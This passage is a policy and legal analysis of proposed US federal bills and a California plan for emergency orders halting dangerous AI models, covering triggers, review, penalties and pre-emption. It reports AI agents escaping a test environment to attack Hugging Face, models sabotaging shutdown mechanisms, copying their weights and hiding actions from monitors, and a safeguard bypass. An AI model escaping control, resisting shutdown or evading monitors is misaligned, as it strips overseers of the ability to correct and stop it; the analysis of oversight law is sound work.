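Both proposals would give companies a right of appeal, but unless Congress also lets them go to court, only the department that issued the order might hear that appeal. Congress could narrow the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from judicial review so that courts can review orders against AI models. Or it could pass a separate law for these orders and bar the department from using export controls instead. Without that bar, an official who found the new procedure too slow could send another is-informed letter.

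## US bills that would create a federal power to halt AI models

No federal statute expressly lets an American official halt an AI model because it is dangerous. Members of Congress began proposing such a power within weeks of the June 2026 order against Anthropic. By early December, there were four proposals, and Congress had passed none of them.

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July that would create a federal power to halt AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026).

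In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The size limits given below for that bill come from a framework Anthropic published in June, which Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Three senators were also negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) summarised its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* in September, before anyone had published a text.

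| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Firms that offer others a system whose training computation would cost over $100 million, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of the most advanced models |
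| Trigger | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as a model escaping control or unintentionally killing ten people | An imminent risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A model judged unsafe |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, in a form still under discussion |
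| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No set end | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Review | A hearing at Commerce, then the federal district court in Washington | A petition to Homeland Security, and the D.C. Circuit | The judge decides before the halt | Federal court |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day per violation, and ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Unpublished | Unpublished |

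### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of the size given in the table and arise in one of three ways. The model might give someone help that isn't publicly available to build or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade its developer's or user's control.

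The Secretary could halt a model's development and internal use as well as its release. This includes stopping a training run, which the European Commission has no clear power to do. The Secretary could also impose narrower limits, such as barring one category of user or allowing the model to run only with certain safeguards. The bill doesn't mention retraining, but an order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. If that action is further training, the developer can retrain the model or leave it suspended.

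In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why the danger left no time for that. The order would expire after 45 days at most, and he couldn't issue another one against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

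The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within thirty days of the request. At the hearing, the department would have to hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge it. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise the Secretary but couldn't block the decision.

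A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it as often as he liked, with a new finding each time. He would have to publish final orders, except for trade secrets and other sensitive details, but the bill doesn't require him to publish provisional ones. Congress would receive a copy of either kind of order within three days.

The very largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give the Secretary a source of evidence besides the developer's own reports and the government's tests.

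Critics can object that such thresholds exclude a great deal of harm. A model that helped thieves steal $900 million or endangered forty hospital patients would not qualify. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused a billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths.

The FRONTIER Act requires only a risk of harm on that scale, not harm that has already occurred, which weakens this objection. Obernolte also defends the bill's narrow scope in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models so that regulation keeps pace without undermining innovation. A high threshold seems right for a power that one official can use overnight, since other laws still apply to smaller harms. But nobody can calculate whether a flaw endangers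 45 people or 55, so the Secretary would still have a lot of discretion.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the risk of building a switch

Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. Under the bill, the department would consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a system down, disable one ability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The duty could also apply to a large company that builds its product on someone else's model.

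The department could order a company to use these controls once it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Some of these incidents involve serious harm, such as ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct nobody intended. Others require no harm, such as when a model sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from its monitors or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

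The order would have to be proportionate, but it would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within sixty days of the order. It wouldn't have to wait for a final order first, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

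*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to both the June export-control order and the Hugging Face breach. But the bill's text fits the breach poorly, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke out. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

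Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. That seems a fair reading of the exclusion, but it doesn't solve the problem that the model was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act handles this case better because it covers internal use, although Commerce would still have to show a catastrophic risk.

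*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. For example, chatbots misunderstand their users every day, and an official who read the phrase about unintended goals literally could call many of those mistakes a loss of control.

Hackers could also target a mandatory switch. American phone companies have to maintain systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and in 2024 Chinese hackers who had broken into several of the companies reportedly reached those systems. Someone who gained control of an AI company's switch could disable a service that hospitals and banks depend on. A criminal might also be able to trigger a shutdown without breaking in, by forging an order. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had sent them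 forged emergency requests in the name of the police.

The bill creates less of a target for attackers than the wiretap comparison suggests, because the company would operate the switch and the government would only send the company an order. Providers of hosted models can already shut them down, so that target exists today. The danger would grow if Homeland Security used its rule-making power to demand a switch the department could operate remotely, which the bill doesn't clearly prohibit. Congress could prohibit that in one sentence and require companies to verify an order through a second channel.

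The sponsors argue that a powerful system nobody can stop is the greater danger. Moran says the bill would ensure that humans "keep the capability to control the technology we build". The bill also directs the department to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern that applies equally to a shutdown caused by an attacker.

### Anthropic's draft and the request to a judge

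Anthropic had called for this kind of government power before its draft became public. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would put into law the Advanced AI Framework the company released in June, and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

Under the draft, to get the order, Commerce would have to persuade a judge of the federal district court in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold. No other federal department or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Developers would also have to test their models and submit to periodic reviews by independent evaluators. They could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

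Anthropic has an interest in these limits because Commerce shut it down in June without asking a judge. A month before the draft became public, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand that the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that technology companies can't be trusted to write the rules for their own products.

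The draft's thresholds are almost the same as those Obernolte and Trahan had already chosen, so they aren't good evidence of self-dealing. But the draft's list of dangers is narrower. As reported, it includes biological weapons but not chemical or nuclear ones, and it omits crimes such as extortion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

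Requiring the official to go to a judge is easier to defend. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, if necessary before hearing the other side, so an official with solid evidence wouldn't lose much time. The main drawback is that judges know little about AI and might hesitate over classified test results they can't easily assess.

### The Senate negotiations

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

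The senators hadn't settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to test their models. If the developers ran the tests, the official deciding whether to block a release would depend on evidence from the company he regulates.

### Who could have acted in June 2026

The June case shows how differently the proposals would work. The publicly known danger was a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon had found. The bypass isn't known to have caused any deaths or damage.

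Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have issued a provisional order on 12 June, assuming Fable's training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. He would have needed to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable's help with hacking created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar incident or one with more than fifty casualties. The order could have lasted until 27 July. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, the order would have expired by 20 July. Lutnick could also have limited it to hacking requests or to users the company hadn't vetted, without mentioning nationality.

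A final order would have been much harder to justify on the public evidence. Anthropic would have argued that the assistance was publicly available, because weaker models found the same software flaws in its own tests. The government could have answered that the bill exempts public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The bill's wording allows both arguments. If Lutnick had won, a final order issued on 27 July would have kept Fable offline until 25 October, or longer if renewed.

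The actual restriction lasted eighteen days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order of that length would probably have ended before the hearing was decided. Anthropic would have received a written explanation, and access to the evidence if it had sought a hearing. But an official could still have taken its main product offline for those eighteen days, and no court could have reviewed whether the evidence justified the order, because courts get that power only after a final order.

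The Act might also have stopped Lutnick from using export controls. It would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue immediately over any order issued another way. But the June letter was based partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models. Commerce could claim that this was a separate reason, and a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

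Homeland Security probably couldn't have acted under the AI Kill Switch Act. People had got past Fable's safeguards, but the model hadn't resisted a shutdown or escaped, and researchers had discovered the problem while testing it. An official could argue that a model helping with hacking is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, but that would stretch a provision mainly about models acting against instructions. Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt because it had earned nothing the year before. That argument depends on the revenue test applying to each model rather than to the company's AI products together.

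If the department had won both arguments, its order could have stayed in force indefinitely. And unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill has no clause to prevent Commerce from sending the same export-control letter anyway.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to a judge that Friday. The draft covers cyberattacks, among other dangers, so the department could have argued that it applied, but it would have needed to show how one bypass threatened harm on the scale the draft covers. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence, which would have been weak support for such a request. The Senate draft is too vague to apply with confidence. It would reportedly create a power to block a release, but Fable was already on the market.

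### Challenges a halt order could face

A new statute would settle some doubts about the government's authority, but developers could still challenge an order under the Constitution. They would probably argue that the order restricts speech, because a chatbot's answers communicate information that users have a right to receive. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that prevent speech before it occurs. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government claimed publication would endanger national security.

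The government would reply that it is restricting a dangerous tool, regardless of the opinions in its output. Courts apply a milder test to rules that don't target opinions. The government must have an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and it may not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court used this test to uphold a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

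A ban on help with hacking would have a good chance of passing this test. Shutting down a chatbot that also answers millions of harmless questions would be harder to defend if a filter could remove the danger. The FRONTIER Act's narrower options would help the government in court if the Secretary used them. A developer that suspected it was being punished for its public statements could also claim retaliation, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

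Due process normally requires the government to hear a company before taking something valuable from it. In an emergency, the government can act first if it offers a prompt hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which concerned orders to close dangerous mines immediately. A company might object that a decision that can take up to forty days under the FRONTIER Act isn't prompt, especially if customers leave in the first week. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a faster answer, but it doesn't guarantee a hearing on the shutdown or access to the evidence.

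While a provisional order is in effect, the FRONTIER Act lets courts hear claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly mention claims that a particular order violates the Constitution. Judges might hear such claims anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must make its intent clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

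Two Supreme Court rulings make it riskier for an agency to claim a shutdown power under an old law, which gives officials a reason to want an explicit one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear permission from Congress for regulatory decisions of vast economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have generally had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency.

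An explicit power can still be misused, but under the FRONTIER Act, the court could set aside a final order as arbitrary if the Secretary had ignored important evidence or failed to explain his reasoning. Most decisions under the export-control law are exempt from that kind of review.

Another weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that it lets Homeland Security impose fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that when the government seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the accused are entitled to a jury. A company fined $20 million a day could claim the same right, though the Court has long allowed agencies to impose some penalties without a jury. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the issue by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the money.

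### Would the states lose their own powers?

Congress can prevent states from regulating a subject, which is called pre-emption. Disagreement over pre-emption has become one of the main obstacles to a federal AI law. Technology companies want a single national standard, while many state politicians and consumer groups fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this restriction. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy and fraud. The restriction is narrower than the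 one in the sponsors' June draft, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because of that change, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

A state power to order a shutdown doesn't obviously fall within any of the three areas. A state requirement for an outside certificate before a model's release would be easier to challenge, since the bill specifically mentions such certificates. Developers might still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal procedure. California's proposal for emergency orders could raise this dispute.

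The bill would override state laws as soon as it took effect but give large developers up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory AI audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the clause into a "floor", which would let states set stricter rules. For example, if federal law gave developers three days to report an incident and a state gave them one, the original clause would override the state's deadline. Under a floor, the state's deadline would still apply. Lieu also wants a floor.

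Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that different rules in fifty states would be especially costly for small businesses. His association estimates that federal pre-emption of state rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as fraud and children's safety with the states.

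Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. In June, the company had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The draft is consistent with that position only if it would itself be a strong federal law.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. He issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening some states with a loss of broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can simply cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

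### Where the proposals stood after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and was still before two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. She had published an outline but no new text.

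The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted to pass it before the old Congress ended. If it doesn't pass by then, his new position should help him reintroduce it.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. After the elections, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senate Democrats were meanwhile debating whether to create a special committee on AI.

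Some kind of action has public support. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement by 4 December on which ideas a final law should include or whether it should override state rules.

The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They will also need Trump's signature, and he has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

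## California's proposal for emergency shutdown orders

California may create a power to halt AI models before Congress does. In November 2026, a state agency recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, with courts reviewing the order afterwards. Two years earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill that would only have required the largest developers to be able to shut down their own models.

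### The duty that Newsom vetoed

California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. The requirement did not cover weights that other people had downloaded, which no developer could recall.

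The developer would also have had to write down when it would carry out a shutdown, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that neglected the duty, seeking an injunction and damages. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought a penalty, which for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. No official other than a judge could have ordered a shutdown, so without a court order the developer would have decided when to use its switch.

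Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said AI rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted in R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction*. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also warned that choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost could give the public false confidence, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. These objections concerned the bill's general approach rather than the shutdown duty in particular.

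Newsom then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their work led to SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which he signed a year later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter touch. The law still addresses catastrophic risk, but leaves out the shutdown capability, the compulsory audits and the rules for cloud companies.

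According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the Act requires developers to have a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a company includes a shutdown plan, the state could penalise it for ignoring the plan, but the company may instead promise a milder response.

### How Newsom came back to the kill switch

SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the requirement mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already begun. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody is known to have been hurt.

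On 18 September 2026, after that breach and similar ones involving Anthropic's models, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It asked for advice on four changes to state law, listed in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The changes would place independent evaluators inside the leading developers, have outsiders verify the developers' safety filings, require developers to have a kill switch with ongoing independent testing, and require them to report any loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. For the kill switch, the order asked only whether a requirement would be feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

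The Government Operations Agency wrote the reply, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the emergency office and four outside experts. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who became the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. The report is dated 16 November, the executive order's deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later.

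### When the state could step in

Under the proposal, developers would remain responsible for containing their own models. The state could intervene if a developer failed to act on an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.

*California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the evidence required for a shutdown as "compelling". A statute would have to define that standard. If it's too strict, officials may still be gathering proof when the damage is done, and if it's too loose, they could shut down a service over one alarming test result.

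It is also unclear when a developer has failed to act. An official might have considered OpenAI's delay in stopping the training run of 20 September a failure to act, while OpenAI would have said it was investigating. A developer may also want to stop a model but be unable to because the model has copied itself to someone else's servers. Ordering the developer to stop it would then achieve little, so the law should specify whether the state may also give orders to cloud providers.

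A shutdown order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it while the case is pending. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. For example, if one customer's agents were attacking a bank, the state would presumably have to consider closing that customer's account before shutting down the whole service. Officials would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

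After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance. If legislators also put that office in charge of issuing the orders, it would be investigating its own decisions.

### Proving that a model can be switched off

Developers would have to show in advance that a shutdown works. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in Dubai, they would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training runs, disable agents and restrict access. According to the report, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, and a complete shutdown would be a last resort.

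An independent evaluator would check each plan. The podcast host Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting, the model copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gaining access to the shutdown controls. This requirement goes well beyond SB 1047 and responds to experiments in which models sabotaged the mechanism meant to stop them. It also partly addresses the worry that hackers will target a compulsory switch, although testers can only find the weaknesses they think to look for.

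The evaluators would need a state licence, which they could lose if they weren't independent or competent enough. In October, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, as quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluators to companies. That would reduce the pressure but not the shortage of qualified people, which Wiblin considers serious. The executive order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for a licence.

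### Limits on using AI to build AI

The report also recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Developers would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

Such a cap would restrict a whole line of research, possibly for years, without any model having misbehaved. The safeguards for emergency orders don't fit it well, because there may be no incident to investigate afterwards and no obvious moment when the danger has passed. A company would need a proper chance to argue against the cap before it was imposed, and there would usually be time for that.

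The cap would also be easy to get around if legislators draft it badly. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel research as something else. Capping the share of computers used for automated research also wouldn't limit the total amount of that research. A developer that devotes 20% of its computers to it could double the amount by doubling its number of computers, and still comply with a 20% cap.

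### What the legislature has to do

California currently has no power to order a shutdown in this way. The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature must pass a law before any official can act on them. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and none appears to have published a bill by early December.

Political conditions for the proposal are better in California than in Washington. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of the state legislature, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". According to Wiblin, Becerra's statement did not mention the cap on automated research. Speaking for Anthropic, global affairs chief Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the group of experts behind SB 53, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation.

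Getting the law into force quickly may be harder. According to Wiblin, a law that the legislature passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house, so a few reluctant Democrats could demand a weaker bill. A bill from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin campaigns for the plan and fears that self-improving AI could arrive by the summer of 2027. Even someone who doubts his forecast might prefer not to wait until 2028 for emergency powers.

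### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

The state can already ask a judge to restrain a company. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, accusing them of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major developer has found.

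Bonta wants an injunction, but he doesn't appear to have asked the court to shut down or withdraw any particular model. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its systems and test them in secure environments. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing until its environments were secure, that would amount to a temporary halt. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls dangerous. This is a demand for money, unlike the Federal Trade Commission's orders to delete models.

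The injunction probably matters more to the state than the fines. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants together would owe up to $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

### Order first, court afterwards

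Bonta filed his suit four months after the breach. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents carried out in less than five days. A lawsuit filed months later can't stop an attack in progress, though it can change how a company behaves in the future.

Courts can move much faster than that in an emergency, but California's rules normally require a party to give notice by 10 a.m. on the court day before an urgent hearing. The 20 September incident happened on a Sunday, so without an exception for unusual circumstances, the state would have got its hearing on Tuesday. An official with the proposed power could have acted on Sunday afternoon.

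The case for letting the state act before a judge rules assumes that the official knows about the incident. The report proposes shortening the usual deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks. If the state learns of a danger a day late, saving a few hours by skipping the judge helps less. During the Hugging Face attack, the victim didn't know for days whose agents it was fighting, so nobody could have told the state whom to order to stop. Skipping the judge is most valuable when an evaluator inside the company sees the problem as it develops and calls the state directly, and the case for it is much weaker without such evaluators.

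The opposing argument is that officials will sometimes be wrong, and that their mistakes may silence lawful speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court said a state may hold back a film before a court has ruled only if the state itself promptly goes to court, bears the burden of proof and gets a quick decision. Under California's proposal, as UA.News describes it, the developer would have to start the case.

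The state could reply that *Freedman* doesn't apply to an order that isn't based on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court exempted a permit rule of this kind from the *Freedman* safeguards but still required adequate standards and effective court review. An order against a model that is hacking into hospitals would probably qualify for this exception, but an order based on a chatbot's answers about an election should not.

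If the state makes a mistake, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order that suspends the shutdown until a fuller hearing. The developer of a hosted model can then restore the service or resume training within hours. But the order won't bring back the customers who left or the working days they lost, and California law generally protects the state from paying damages for discretionary decisions. The rule on notice also applies to developers, so a company that receives a shutdown order on a Friday evening may have to wait until Tuesday for a hearing.

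A judge deciding that quickly is likely to catch only obvious errors, such as an order against the wrong model or one that closes an entire service when a filter would be enough. If the state submits a plausible technical report about a catastrophe, few judges will lift the order before hearing from experts. The developer would still be better off than under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which delays court review of the evidence until the government has issued a final order.

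Letting the state act first seems justified for a very short period. A mistaken two-day shutdown does limited and mostly reversible damage, but an escaped model may be impossible to retrieve. This argument weakens each day the order lasts. The legislature could require the state to file its evidence in court within a day of issuing an order, and have the order lapse unless a judge confirms it within a week. The state could still act quickly, and the company wouldn't have to prove that its model is safe before getting it back.

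### How a state order could reach a model used worldwide

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's courts have power over both companies. The state could stop a model without seizing any servers by ordering the company's managers to shut it down. They could do so from San Francisco even if the servers were in Texas and most of the users were abroad. Those users would lose access, as foreign users did when the US government acted against Anthropic in June.

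Developers would probably object that California was regulating business beyond its borders. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. It rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. But that law regulated sales within California, and a worldwide shutdown would go further. In older rulings, courts disapproved of states directly controlling transactions that take place entirely outside their borders. The state's case would be strongest if it could show that the danger threatened Californians or that staff in California were running the model.

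A proposed ballot initiative, filed with the California Attorney General, would have covered AI research and development in the state and the supply of AI systems to Californian users. It would have excluded activity wholly outside California with no material connection to the state's users, facilities or staff.

A developer based elsewhere might be able to obey a shutdown order by cutting off only its users in California. It could identify most of them by billing address and internet connection, much as OpenAI did when it blocked ChatGPT in Italy. This would protect Californians from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but not from an agent that attacks California's power grid from a data centre in another state. To stop that agent, the order would have to apply to the model itself.

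The Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the federal government's operations, so California couldn't order the Pentagon to switch off a model on military systems. Ordering the supplier to do it wouldn't work either if the supplier has no technical control over the copy, as was the case with Anthropic and the Pentagon's version of Claude. Congress could restrict California's power further by passing a law that overrides state law.

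## Does concentrating the power to halt AI create risk?

Concentrating the power to halt AI is risky if nobody can quickly correct the person who holds it. Spreading the power is risky too, because everyone may wait for somebody else to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrating nor spreading access to powerful AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends partly on whether people can contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account.

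### The eight cases compared

The table asks the same five questions of each case. Where a case covers several orders or bills, one example stands for the rest.

| Case | Who finds the danger | Who gives the order | Evidence needed | Duration | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own pauses | Its staff | Its management | Whatever the company thinks sufficient | Until the company is satisfied | Its board |
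| FTC deletion orders | The FTC | The FTC, sometimes with a court | Unlawful collection or use of data | Permanent | A federal court, though no company has contested one |
| China's rules | The provider or the internet regulator | The regulator | Illegal content or a missing filing | Usually until corrected | A court in theory |
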